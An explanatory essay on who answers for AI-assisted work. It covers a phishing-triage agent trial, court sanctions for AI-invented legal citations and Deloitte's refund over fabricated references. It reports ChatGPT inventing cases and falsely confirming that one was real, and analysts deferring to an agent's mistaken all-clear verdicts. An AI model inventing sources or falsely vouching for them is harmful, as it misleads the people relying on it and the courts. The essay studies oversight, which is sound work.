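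Another remedy is to have an agent run every possible analysis. Four decisions with two options each give 16 analyses, and an agent that has written the code for one can run the rest quickly. If 15 of the 16 put the service above the board's threshold, the choices hardly matter. If eight do, the analyst can show the board which choices change the result and ask what it means by productivity. The people with formal authority over the service would then make the judgement that was decided by a coin toss in the trial.

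### Phishing emails, which do have a right answer

A security analyst has to decide whether a suspicious email is phishing, an attempt to trick someone into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. Experts can usually determine the correct answer. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested Microsoft's AI agent, which judges whether emails reported by employees are phishing and explains its reasons. Bono works at Microsoft, which ran the trial.

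In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails. One group worked without AI. A second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the suspected threats at the top of the list. A third received the emails in that order but did not know that an agent had sorted them. The agent had made no mistakes on the original sample of 93 emails, so Bono altered some verdicts by hand. Each list contained one real threat the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email it had supposedly flagged.

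Bono measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of flagged emails that are threats with the share of threats that get flagged. Analysts without AI scored 0.53. Those with an agent that made no errors scored 0.93, an increase that Bono puts at 77 percent. Those with an agent that flagged 80 percent of the threats, and was right about 80 percent of the time when it flagged an email, scored 0.77, an increase of 48 percent.

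The smaller figure is the better guide to ordinary use, since Microsoft's measurements on large samples were close to 80 percent. At that level the agent did not significantly change the share of threats caught. Accuracy rose because there were far fewer false alarms. Both figures also include decisions that no analyst made, because the agent in Microsoft's product closes the emails it considers harmless. Bono counted the agent's verdicts on those emails and the analysts' verdicts on the rest.

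When the agent raised a false alarm, analysts who saw its verdict were no more likely to wrongly report a threat than analysts without AI. They deferred much more to its all-clear verdicts. When the agent wrongly cleared a threat, they missed the threat 46 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for analysts without AI.

Bono concludes that having people recheck cleared emails brings little benefit, but the benefit appears to depend on how harmful a missed threat would be. The agent cleared 20 emails in each list, one of them wrongly. Analysts caught that threat 54 percent of the time and wrongly flagged 14 percent of the 19 harmless emails, or about 2.7 of them. Rechecking therefore adds about five false alarms for every threat caught. Leaving aside the analysts' time, rechecking reduces harm if a missed threat is more than five times as harmful as a false alarm. Many companies would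 consider one stolen password far worse than five harmless emails in quarantine.

An employer can weigh this choice because it can count both kinds of mistake. It can keep formal authority with the analyst, or openly give the agent authority over cleared emails and audit a sample. The cooperative's board could do neither for the choice of a productivity measure.

### Invented citations in court

A lawyer's brief involves both kinds of question. Which argument to put first is a judgement call, but whether a cited case exists is a matter of fact that a lawyer can usually check in a legal database within a minute. The court sanctions below concern the second kind.

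The first widely known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in the federal court in Manhattan. Roberto Mata sued the airline, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find precedents and received several cases that did not exist. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered yes. A system that outputs only a score can't give this kind of false reassurance. When the judge demanded copies of the decisions, the lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had written.

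Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca had signed the brief. LoDuca had read none of the cases. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the false cases after others questioned them. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he faulted the lawyers for not checking what the tool produced and then misleading the court.

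Later cases show different ways for the same failure to happen.

| Case | What went wrong | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Park v. Kim*, federal appeals court in New York, January 2024 | A lawyer cited a case that ChatGPT had invented | Referral to the court's disciplinary panel |
| *Lacey v. State Farm*, California, May 2025 | One firm sent another an outline containing false citations from AI, and neither checked them | The firms had to pay about $31,000 |
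| *Johnson v. Dunn*, Alabama, July 2025 | A lawyer added ChatGPT's citations to court filings without checking them | Public reprimands and removal from the case for three lawyers, and referral to the state bar |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, federal appeals court in New Orleans, February 2026 | A lawyer filed an AI-drafted brief with invented quotations and misstatements of the law | $2,500 |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens*, federal appeals court in Cincinnati, March 2026 | Two lawyers filed briefs with more than two dozen false or misleading citations | $15,000 each, plus the other side's legal fees |

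The penalties have not risen steadily, partly because judges consider how lawyers behave after someone finds the errors. In *Fletcher*, the judges indicated that a more candid lawyer would probably have received a lighter penalty. In *Johnson*, Judge Anna Manasco thought that fines and embarrassment had failed to deter lawyers and that stronger sanctions were needed. Two of the three lawyers she sanctioned had not used ChatGPT, but their names were on the filings.

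In *Whiting*, the lawyers refused to tell the court how they had prepared their briefs, including whether they had used AI. The judges could punish them anyway, because a lawyer is responsible for a false citation whatever its source. The High Court in London took a similar view in June 2025 in the case of a solicitor who had relied on his client's research. His filing cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist.

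*Lacey* nearly had a worse result, because the retired judge supervising the exchange of evidence almost relied on invented law. He wrote that the brief's authorities had persuaded him, or at least interested him, until he looked them up. Opposing lawyers usually have a strong reason to look up each cited case, which gives courts a check on invented citations that hospitals and consultants' clients generally lack.

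That check doesn't cover judgement calls. A lawyer could confirm every citation and still let the software choose the theory of the case, leave out a promising defence and recommend a settlement. If those choices were defensible, the opposing side would have no error to report.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main US professional body for lawyers, dealt with both problems in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, which applies existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool's abilities and limits well enough to use it competently. They must also protect clients' confidential information and correct false statements to a court. They may not leave work that calls for their professional judgement to the tool, and if its output will influence a significant decision in the case, they must tell the client. Firms' managers must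 set policies and train their staff. The opinion is advisory, since each state makes its own rules, but most of those rules follow the ABA's model.

How much a lawyer has to check depends on the tool and the task. The opinion gives the example of a tool that summarises many contracts. A lawyer who has checked its summaries against the originals for a smaller set, and found them accurate, need not reread every contract.

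Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a signed brief certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their knowledge and after reasonable inquiry. The lawyer is answerable for that inquiry, but the signature doesn't show whether they made it. In *Mata*, the court could not tell from LoDuca's signature on the brief that he had not.

The arrangement has advantages. The judge doesn't have to work out who typed what into which program, and the injured party knows whom to pursue. It also gives lawyers a reason to check, although a small fine may not be enough. Suppose checking a brief's citations takes three hours of a lawyer's time, worth $900. If 5 percent of unchecked briefs contain an invented case and courts notice 80 percent of those, a $5,000 fine costs a lawyer who doesn't check an average of $200 per brief, so skipping the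 check saves money. If being caught costs $50,000 in total, because the lawyer also loses the case and some clients, the average rises to $2,000 and checking is cheaper.

A lawyer who signs a brief without reading it is seldom a moral crumple zone (a person blamed for a failure they had little control over), because a lawyer can look up every case the brief cites. The term might fit a junior lawyer whose firm allows an hour for a brief that needs a day. The duties the ABA places on managers matter most in that situation, because the firm decided how much time the lawyer had to check the brief.

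The signature is even weaker evidence for judgement calls. Cornelißen reports that the researchers behind the farm trial draw this conclusion for organisations, which treat a signed recommendation as proof of independent judgement. A supervisor who asked the analysts in that trial to justify their choices would have heard fluent and relevant reasons, many of them the agent's. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) sets a higher standard for an analyst's own work. Before signing, the analyst should be able to explain why each choice suits the question and how the conclusions would change under the alternatives. An analyst who has heard only one side can probably explain the choices but would struggle to explain how the alternatives would change the conclusions.

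### A consultancy's refund

Consultants have no general equivalent of Rule 11, so their responsibility for AI-drafted work depends mainly on their contract. In 2025 the Australian government published a report on an automated system that penalises welfare recipients who miss job-seeking obligations. It had agreed to pay Deloitte about A$440,000 for the report. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

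In October 2025 Deloitte issued a corrected version of the report that disclosed the use of an OpenAI language model, and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The employment department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

That reassurance suggests the consultants hadn't based their recommendations on the missing sources, since removing those sources should otherwise have changed something. If so, the references misled readers about why they should believe the recommendations. The consultants may have reached sound conclusions from interviews and the system's own records, but a reader of the original report couldn't tell. As in the farm trial, the stated reasons were a poor guide to how the work had been done.

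Deloitte had formal authority over what its report recommended, and the government over whether to act on it. The language model's effective authority is unknown, because disclosing its use doesn't reveal which choices it influenced. Deloitte's accountability was limited to a partial refund. People penalized under the system had a stake in whether the review was sound, but they had no contract to enforce.

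Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, reports that a researcher who delegates an analysis needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether someone can reproduce the results. Cornelißen recommends also recording which alternatives the agent proposed and which of them a person examined. A client could require such a record in the contract and look up a dozen of the references before paying the last instalment.
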